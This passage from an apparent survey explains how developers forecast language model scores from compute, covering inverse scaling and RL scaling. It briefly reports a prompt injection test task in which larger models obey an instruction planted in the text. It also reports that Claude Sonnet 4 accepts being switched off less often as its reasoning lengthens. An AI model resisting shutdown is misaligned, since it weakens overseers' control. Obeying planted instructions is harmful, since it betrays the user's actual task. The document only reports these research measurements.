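Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had earlier found that an average over tasks was much easier to predict than any one of them. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text from the web and other sources. They predicted loss first and then the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks:

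error rate = c − k·e^(−γL),

where c, k and γ are fitted constants. The table gives the percentage errors in predicting their 6.9-billion-parameter models from runs with about a twentieth of the compute. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
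| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

(These are percentages of the error rate, so they look worse than Bhagia's percentages of accuracy. For a model that gets 20% of answers wrong, a miss of 4 points is 20% of the error rate but only 5% of the accuracy.)

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and of similar size, the error in the average would typically be about a quarter of the error on a single task. That reduction is far too small to explain an error of 0.05%, so luck must also have contributed. The 1.4-billion-parameter model accounted for nearly 90% of the compute behind the forecast. When Gadre and colleagues removed it from the fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Predicting loss took much less compute, with an error of 0.7% from runs that used 300 times less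 compute than the target.

The choice of tasks also made the average easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues had results for 46 tasks but averaged only the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points. A developer could use such an average to check whether a training recipe is improving in general, but someone who needs the model for one job would learn little from it.

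### From compute straight to the score

The direct method leaves out loss and fits one curve from compute to the score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a curve with only two constants:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose a model scores 20% with 10²¹ FLOP and 40% with 10²². Then −ln Q falls from 1.61 to 0.92, a factor of 0.57. Applying that factor again gives 59% at 10²³ and 74% at 10²⁴, while dividing by it gives 6% at 10²⁰. The gains are small at first, then large, then small again. Schaeffer's formula for all-or-nothing answers produces the same shape, but with parameters in place of compute.

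Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter and a fixed mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. The largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K math problems, and the error on HumanEval was 1.7 points. In a comparison that seems to cover only the multiple-choice benchmarks, the direct curve had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the way errors compound.

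Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They merged their two curves into one and found it less reliable, and on CommonsenseQA the merged curve did not vary with model size at all. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the merged curve had seven constants fitted to only the final scores of 16 models. With the two-step version, the researchers could also fit the relationship between loss and accuracy to about 1,400 measurements made during training.

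The forecasts also extrapolated over different ranges, at most 6.7-fold in one study and 80- to 200-fold in the other. Compute alone describes the OLMo 2 models poorly, since they were trained on roughly 400 to 600 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 to 200 for the ladder models. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their law for such models that has separate terms for parameters and tokens. Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points.

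The direct law holds only under certain conditions. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because small scores were too noisy, so their method can be used only once an ability is visible. When they repeated the experiment with web pages from the C4 collection as the only training text, general question answering scores still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance however much compute they used.

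### Why another team found most tasks unpredictable

In contrast to these results, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, concluded that only 39% of tasks scale predictably. They went back to Gadre's 46 tasks and plotted the score on each against loss. They counted a task as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss like the one in Gadre's formula. Eighteen tasks passed. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

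- Inverse: scores got worse as loss improved.
- Nonmonotonic: scores changed direction.
- Noisy: scores improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: there was no clear pattern.
- Breakthrough: scores stayed flat and then rose steeply.

The paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so the exact share depends on judgment. The definition is also strict because it counts a breakthrough task as a failure, even though the S-shaped curves of Bhagia and Krajewski are designed for scores that start flat and then climb.

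Most of the remaining disagreement comes from which tasks each team looked at and whether it averaged their scores. The 46 tasks include many on which Gadre's small models had barely started to improve, while Krajewski's 12 are popular benchmarks on which larger models make steady progress. Averaging also hides irregular tasks. For example, CommonsenseQA was one of the 17 tasks in Gadre's smooth average, but Lourie, Hu and Cho found that its scores changed direction.

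The same benchmark can also scale smoothly in one study and not in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with those from DataDecide, another public collection of models. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved more cleanly in DataDecide, where the test used a different number of answer options and other prompts. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, showed a clearer trend in Gadre's models. It showed none in DataDecide, because those models' losses covered too narrow a range. The 39% therefore describes one set of models and tests, and Lourie, Hu and Cho expect that better techniques could raise it. Developers can't assume that a benchmark that scaled smoothly elsewhere will do so in their own models, so they have to check.

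### Wrong answers move too

Some irregularity comes from metrics that give no partial credit, but multiple-choice tests have a further problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to accuracy one question at a time:

1. The model gives the text of the correct answer some probability, out of everything it could write next, and this determines the loss on that answer.
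2. The evaluator adds up the probabilities of all the listed options and works out the correct answer's share of the total.
3. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the largest share.

The first step involves only the correct answer, but the other two also depend on each wrong answer. For example, suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is correct. The probabilities below are invented, and the remaining probability goes to text that isn't among the options.

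| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probability of B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss on A | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| A's share of the three options | 50% | 36% | 62% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Point awarded | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss on A falls by 0.69 at each step. But the medium model also gives more probability to B, which sounds plausible, so it gets the question wrong where the small model got it right. The Brier score, which Schaeffer's earlier paper used to smooth out apparent jumps, also gets worse and then better.

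The study measured this effect in five families of open models on 12 benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, training compute had a correlation above 0.75 with the log-probability of the correct answer for about 90% of the questions. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers instead used the correct answer's share of the probability among the answer options. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlation again. Other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

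Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They also argue that these variations do not simply cancel out when averaged over questions. If larger models come to favor a tempting wrong answer on many questions at once, this lowers the score for the whole benchmark but doesn't show up in the loss on the correct answers.

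Still, they measured single questions, and the whole-benchmark scores in Krajewski's experiments were much more regular. The wrong answers are also hard to use. When Bhagia and colleagues included them in the loss, the second step of the forecast became more accurate on average, but the first became a weak point. On MMLU, the final error for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%.

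### When equal loss means equal scores

A two-step forecast assumes that models with the same loss get the same score, however they reached that loss. In their small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues relied on evidence for this from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that this held among models with the same pretraining data, even when they differed in size, network design, training settings or tokenizer. A developer can therefore reuse its curve from loss to score when it enlarges or redesigns a model, but needs a new curve when it changes the pretraining data.

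Some of Gadre's models were trained on C4 and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the two groups on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on C4 text, both groups' scores followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group appeared to be ahead. Loss on one kind of text reflects only part of what a model has learned, so models trained on different collections can have the same loss even though they have learned different things.

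Sharing data may not always be enough to make smaller models good predictors of a larger model's scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. The two OLMo 2 models also had the same data mixture, but Bhagia and colleagues found that each model's accuracy followed a different curve when the models had to answer MMLU questions with a letter, and they had to fit the two curves separately.

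Average loss also omits detail that might help a forecast. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a model's scores from its earlier scores and its probabilities on 256,000 separate tokens. The network learned from 144 public training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 points. Fitted S-shaped curves had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they were given the true future loss. The network's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual results, so its uncertainty estimates were about right.

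The comparison favors the network somewhat more than it appears to, because the network used the new run's early scores and the fitted curves didn't. A version of the network that used those scores but no token probabilities had nearly as low an error on MMLU (2.11 points against 2.02), though on HellaSwag the token probabilities cut the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points. The method can help a developer decide whether to continue a run that is a fifth complete, but unlike OpenAI's and Meta's methods, it doesn't use small models to predict a large one.

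### Forecasts from models that score near zero

Both the one-step and two-step methods need small models that score above chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that researchers had not tested earlier methods on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the test easier. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some of its words masked. In another, it sees only the beginning of the solution. A third version lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. The strength of the hint, H, can be set anywhere from zero upward, and at zero the test is the original one. On GSM8K, models from an open family called Delphi scored close to nothing without hints until they reached 10²² FLOP. With half the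 words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7%.

The team then fitted one S-shaped curve to all the models and all the hint levels together:

score = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

F is the level at which scores stay flat before the ability appears, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped part. The formula adds the effects of compute and hints, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6. Raising H by 0.5 then adds 3 to the sum, as much as two tenfold increases in compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and given that hint should score the same as an unaided one trained with 10²² FLOP. The developer can therefore use small models' scores with hints to help predict large models' scores without hints, by setting H to zero.

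Using the stronger-model version, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the curve to Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP and predicted the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast came within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints missed by 13 points, and by 12 even when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOP. They also tested several model families and added two harder benchmarks, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Across all of these tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

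This forecast extends much further than the two- to fourfold warning that Snell and colleagues got from fine-tuning, but the evidence for it is still thin. The thousandfold forecast rests on one large model and one benchmark, and the helper was a Llama 3.1 model that had access to the solution. The method needs worked solutions or a model that is already good at the task. It also assumes that a hint is worth the same amount of compute at every level of ability, which fitted some combinations of models and hints better than others. The main comparison excluded benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero without hints, because a forecast of zero would have been trivially correct. So the published tests do not show whether developers can use hints to predict when a family of models will first succeed at a task that even its largest member cannot yet do.

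## Tasks on which more scale makes models worse

On some tasks, models score worse as they are scaled up, which researchers call inverse scaling. Most methods for forecasting a model's scores assume that they will rise with scale, or at worst stay flat for a while first. A developer who overlooks inverse scaling can pay more for a model that does a particular job worse.

A larger model can do worse on some tasks even though its loss is lower. A model lowers its loss by getting better at predicting what people write, including their clichés, misconceptions and errors in logic, and some tasks require an answer that people rarely write.

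### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks on which models get worse with scale, and reported it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with correct answers, explained why the task mattered, and plotted the scores of GPT-3 models of different sizes. The prizes ranged from $5,000 to $100,000.

The organizers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case a trend appeared only in the models that entrants could use. Crowd workers answered a sample of questions from each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. This check was necessary because a task with wrong official answers would almost certainly show inverse scaling. Reviewers then judged how strong and general the trend was, how much the task mattered, and whether the finding was new.

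The contest drew 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes. No entrant made a strong enough case for real-world harm to win a higher prize. Because the entrants were searching for inverse scaling, the number of winners doesn't show how common it is.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four proposed causes.

| Proposed cause | Task | Example | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
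| Memorized text overrides instructions | Memo Trap | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text | Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
| An easier task resembles the real one | NeQA | Which is a beagle *not* a type of, dog or pigeon? | pigeon | dog |
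| Solved examples are correct but misleading | Hindsight Neglect | David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5. He gained $5. Was the bet a good decision? | No | Yes |

Memo Trap gave one of the most consistent results. Larger models scored lower in most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

The evidence from Modus Tollens is weaker. In most model families, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% in small models to nearly zero in large ones. But the correct answer to every question is "Yes", so a small model can get full marks by always agreeing. Larger models may have learned a logical error that people often make, or their default answer may have changed. TruthfulQA, an earlier test built around popular misconceptions, provides a better example of models imitating human errors. Larger models also gave fewer correct answers on that test.

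The NeQA questions came from an existing science test, with "not" inserted after "is". Small models scored about as well as random guessing. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, many model families scored worse than that, apparently because the models had learned to answer the original question but still missed the "not".

In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The question that follows breaks this pattern. David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins, even though the bet's expected value is a loss of $46.70. Larger models were more likely to learn the misleading rule that a winning bet is a good one.

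### Curves that turn around

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and one improved with size. On the other six, scores fell and then began to recover as models grew, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. The table gives accuracy on five of the tasks. In Redefine, models must answer a question about a familiar symbol that has been given a new meaning, such as π = 462.

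| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Modus Tollens | 100% | 0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

The proposed explanation for the recovery is that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can do the real one. Suppose a test has two options per question. A model does the real task on a share *t* of the questions, does the easier task on a share *d*, which always leads to the wrong answer, and guesses on the rest. Then

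score = t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2.

In an invented example, a small model with *t* and *d* both at zero scores 50%. A medium model with *t* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.6 scores 25%, even though it is better at the real task. A large model with *t* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2 scores 75%. The score falls whenever *d* grows faster than *t*. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it fits some tasks better than others. For example, it is less clear that a larger model should get better at ignoring a quotation it has memorized.

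On four of the six tasks labeled "U-shaped", the recovery was only partial, and the largest PaLM model still scored lower than the smallest. But of the four tasks that remained inverse, PaLM got worse at every step in size only on Redefine.

Changing the prompt also helped. When the prompt included one solved example, none of the 11 tasks still counted as inverse scaling. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, the largest model's accuracy rose to 89% on NeQA and 82.5% on Memo Trap. Writing these prompts took some manual work, and most users don't supply a worked example.

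Performance can also improve with scale and then worsen. In a contest task called Prompt Injection, a model must capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions they contain. The last sentence is an instruction, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. Up to about 10²¹ training FLOP, the loss on the correct output fell as models learned to copy the text. Beyond that, it rose in every model family as larger models began to obey the instruction. Some of the models with the highest loss had been trained to follow instructions or act as helpful assistants. A developer with only models below 10²¹ FLOP would have forecast steady improvement.

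It is therefore unsafe to extrapolate a trend in either direction on tasks like these. On another task, repeating a sentence without fixing its mistakes, the score of Anthropic's largest model changed direction several times during one training run. Formulas that allow bends can describe such a curve, but usually only after the turn has begun.

### Longer reasoning, lower accuracy

Using more compute to run a model can also hurt its performance. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning usually helps. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which it hurts. They tested nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they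 let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the answers with the shortest and longest reasoning.

Claude Opus 4 became less accurate on trivial counting questions when asked to reason at length. In each question, you have an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits you have, but the prompt also contains irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code. The answer is always two. With longer reasoning, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements, and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate with the probability statements and improved with the code as it reasoned longer. However, it had trouble with trivial questions worded like famous puzzles, such as one that describes the birthday paradox for people "in a room" and asks how many rooms there are.

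In a second task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time had the strongest correlation with the real grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Adding several solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this in every model except o3-mini.

On logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini did better when asked to reason more, but when the researchers didn't set the length, the models' longer answers were less accurate than their shorter ones. A model that has made a wrong turn may write more because it has not found the answer, so a long answer can result from an error rather than cause it. This could also explain the largest drop in the study, R1's fall from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers on the counting task with five distractors.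 R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set the length. Experiments that set the length are therefore better evidence of what a developer would get by paying for more reasoning.

Gema and colleagues designed most of their tasks to expose this problem. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. They also gave the contest's tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and found that longer reasoning seldom hurt and often helped. The tasks on which larger models do worse are therefore mostly different from those on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

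Longer reasoning can also change how models answer questions about their own preferences. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning lengthened, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

Different training may remove the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning quality and penalized excess length, accuracy peaked at 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

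### More pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, for example, on about 1,900. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the extra initial training can make a model perform worse once the developer trains it further for a particular use.

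The researchers studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, using copies saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions. Compared with the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion was now as much as 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token copy was about as good as a copy with half its pretraining. By the C ≈ 6ND rule, the extra 0.7 trillion tokens took about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost roughly $8,000 at the H100 price and utilization assumed earlier for GPT-3.

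The saved copies all came from one run, in which the learning rate was still falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues removed this complication by training models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and letting the learning rate fall to zero in each run. They then added random noise to the finished models' parameters, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. Up to a point, the benefit of more pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but beyond that point, more pretraining made the altered models worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

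A simplified network shows why there is a turning point. It has two layers of width *d* and learns features of the data one at a time, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². Random noise of size γ in the parameters then disturbs that feature, which raises the expected loss by 2dγ²σ. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ)·σ,

so each new feature helps only if its strength is greater than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss of the altered network by 3.0, and one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5. A feature of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. More noise, or more drastic fine-tuning, moves the turning point to an earlier stage of pretraining.

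A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model may then learn less of what the developer wants to teach it. In some of the small experiments, extra pretraining still did harm even when the researchers picked the best learning rate for each model.

The evidence for larger models is reassuring so far. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, which was affected. They did not test reinforcement learning. The risk is clearest for developers who plan to pretrain a very small model for a very long time and then change it substantially.

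### Large models that write too much

The contest's tasks were unusual by design. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks, using 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. The mean gap on these problems was 28.4 points.

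Hakim argues that large models do worse on these problems because they elaborate too much and introduce errors. To test this, Hakim gave the selected problems to three small and four large models and told them to answer in under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 words for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The word limits removed about two thirds of the gap, but the effect varied by benchmark.

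| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |

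The reversal described in the paper's title occurred on two benchmarks that together contributed only 24 problems. On BoolQ, short answers did not help.

The selection of problems also inflates the effect. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly, and some of those failures would have come from an unlucky choice of wording. Almost any new prompt might have fixed some of them, and the experiment had no comparison prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity. A program also had to extract each answer from the model's response, which can be harder when the response is long, so marking errors may account for part of the gap. The result is still useful to someone choosing a model, because a large model that loses to a small one under one prompt may win under another.

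### How common the problem is in recent models

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, provide the broadest count of inverse scaling. They tested 19 open models that answer questions about images, from four families released in 2025 and 2026, on eight standard benchmarks. They divided the benchmarks into subtasks, such as organic chemistry or visual jigsaws, and compared every pair of models in the same family. They counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one.

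The larger model did worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In comparisons between only the smallest and largest models in a family, the larger one did worse in 9 of 666, or 1.4%. Most of the cases are therefore dips partway up the size range. In 87% of the affected subtasks, scores went up and down with size instead of falling steadily.

Some of these dips are probably chance. Only 133 of the 375 cases would pass an ordinary significance test, even without a correction for the thousands of comparisons. Others are too large to dismiss as chance. On the jigsaw subtask, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, and the 32-billion version scored 22 points lower. In another family, Molmo 2, smaller models also beat larger ones on jigsaws. But models in one family can differ in training data and in how they process images, so size may not be the cause.

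Prompting accounts for much of the effect here too. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the smaller model still led by a large margin in 96 of the 375 cases, and the larger model led by a similar margin in 101. Reasoning did not necessarily fix the rest. In 251 cases the smaller model became less accurate, which narrowed the gap without any improvement in the larger one. The researchers had also picked the cases for their large gaps, so some gaps would have shrunk on any retest.

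These counts suggest that inverse scaling affects a few percent of ordinary test material, and less when the models compared differ greatly in size. Hakim's 7.7% is higher partly because it counts single problems, on which luck matters more than on whole subtasks. The contest's strongest examples had weakened by 2023, when GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens and Hindsight Neglect, though not on Memo Trap. None of these studies compares different sizes of the leading closed models of 2026, so it is unknown how much inverse scaling remains in them.

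Prompting seems to explain more than half of the measured effect, but no single way of prompting works in every case. Hakim's large models improved when they wrote less, while PaLM improved on most of the contest's tasks when it wrote out its reasoning. Researchers who find that a smaller model does better on a task should try several prompts on both models before concluding that the extra scale did harm.

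## Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

Scaling laws for loss describe only pretraining. Since 2024, developers have also put growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning (RL) and into the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which RL for Grok 4 took about as much compute as pretraining. Developers cannot predict from a pretraining loss curve alone how much this extra compute will improve a model.

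In the kind of RL that most of these studies use, the model tries each training problem several times and a program checks the answers. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

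Researchers track progress by the pass rate, the share of correct answers on problems outside the training set. It can't go above 100%, so its curve has to flatten eventually, unlike a power law without a floor.

### Forecasting a run from its first half

Khatri and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of a single chip) to find out whether RL can be as predictable as pretraining. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

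R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000, excluding the earliest 1,500, gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely.

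The 100,000-hour forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. On the fitted curve (C_mid = 10,909, B = 1.70), the model reaches 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run could add only about 3 percentage points to the pass rate. For comparison, when Khatri and colleagues repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points in either direction. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, was a somewhat harder test. Its pass rate followed a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours until the run ended at 45,000, and the curve rises from 90% to 98% of the total gain over that period.

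The choice of formula matters most for estimating the ceiling. In the invented example below, the true pass rate follows an S-curve with R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 hours and B = 1. The last column shows values from a power law with a ceiling, A − D/C^b, that passes exactly through the first three points.

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
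| 40,000 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 80,000 | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| 640,000 | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Ceiling | 60.0% | 73.3% |

At twice the compute of the last fitted data point, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point, but their ceilings are 13 points apart. Khatri and colleagues had the same problem with their largest run. A power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 100%, but starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 74%. The S-curve gave a ceiling of 64.5% for both ranges.

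Late in training, the two formulas agree. When C is much larger than C_mid, the fraction 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x, and the S-curve becomes

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B,

which is a power law with a ceiling. A power law fitted only to late results therefore finds the right ceiling, but by then the developer has already paid for most of the run.

### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also used the fitted curves to compare training methods. Four changes clearly raised the ceiling.

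| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 71% |
| Limit on answer length raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 61% | 64.5% |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 61% | 64.5% |

The arithmetic matters because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. The choice of loss function, which turns rewards into updates, also had a large effect. Other choices, such as how to normalize advantages or whether to penalize long answers, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

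But whether a change raises the ceiling depends on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings all stayed within the 2-point error margin. Even the 32-bit arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model, although it still helped Scout.

A change that raises the performance ceiling can look like a mistake early in training. The model made half its eventual gain in about 2,500 hours with the shorter answer limit, but needed about 11,300 with the longer one. According to the fitted curves, after 5,000 hours the shorter-limit run had made 79% of its gain and the longer-limit run only 18%. A developer comparing them at that point would probably have picked the run with the lower ceiling.

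The S-curve also describes only runs that stay stable. Khatri and colleagues' original method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit before they finished. Because the curve doesn't account for such a collapse, they recommend watching the share of unfinished answers as a warning sign.

RL forecasts have covered larger increases in compute in video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing networks at Google DeepMind and predicted results at up to 100 times the compute. Raw game scores did not extrapolate well because games award points unevenly, so the team compared pairs of networks on the same levels, counted how often each scored higher, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points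 in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, the network with more compute would win about four times out of five. In one of the games, though, the best network size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a check

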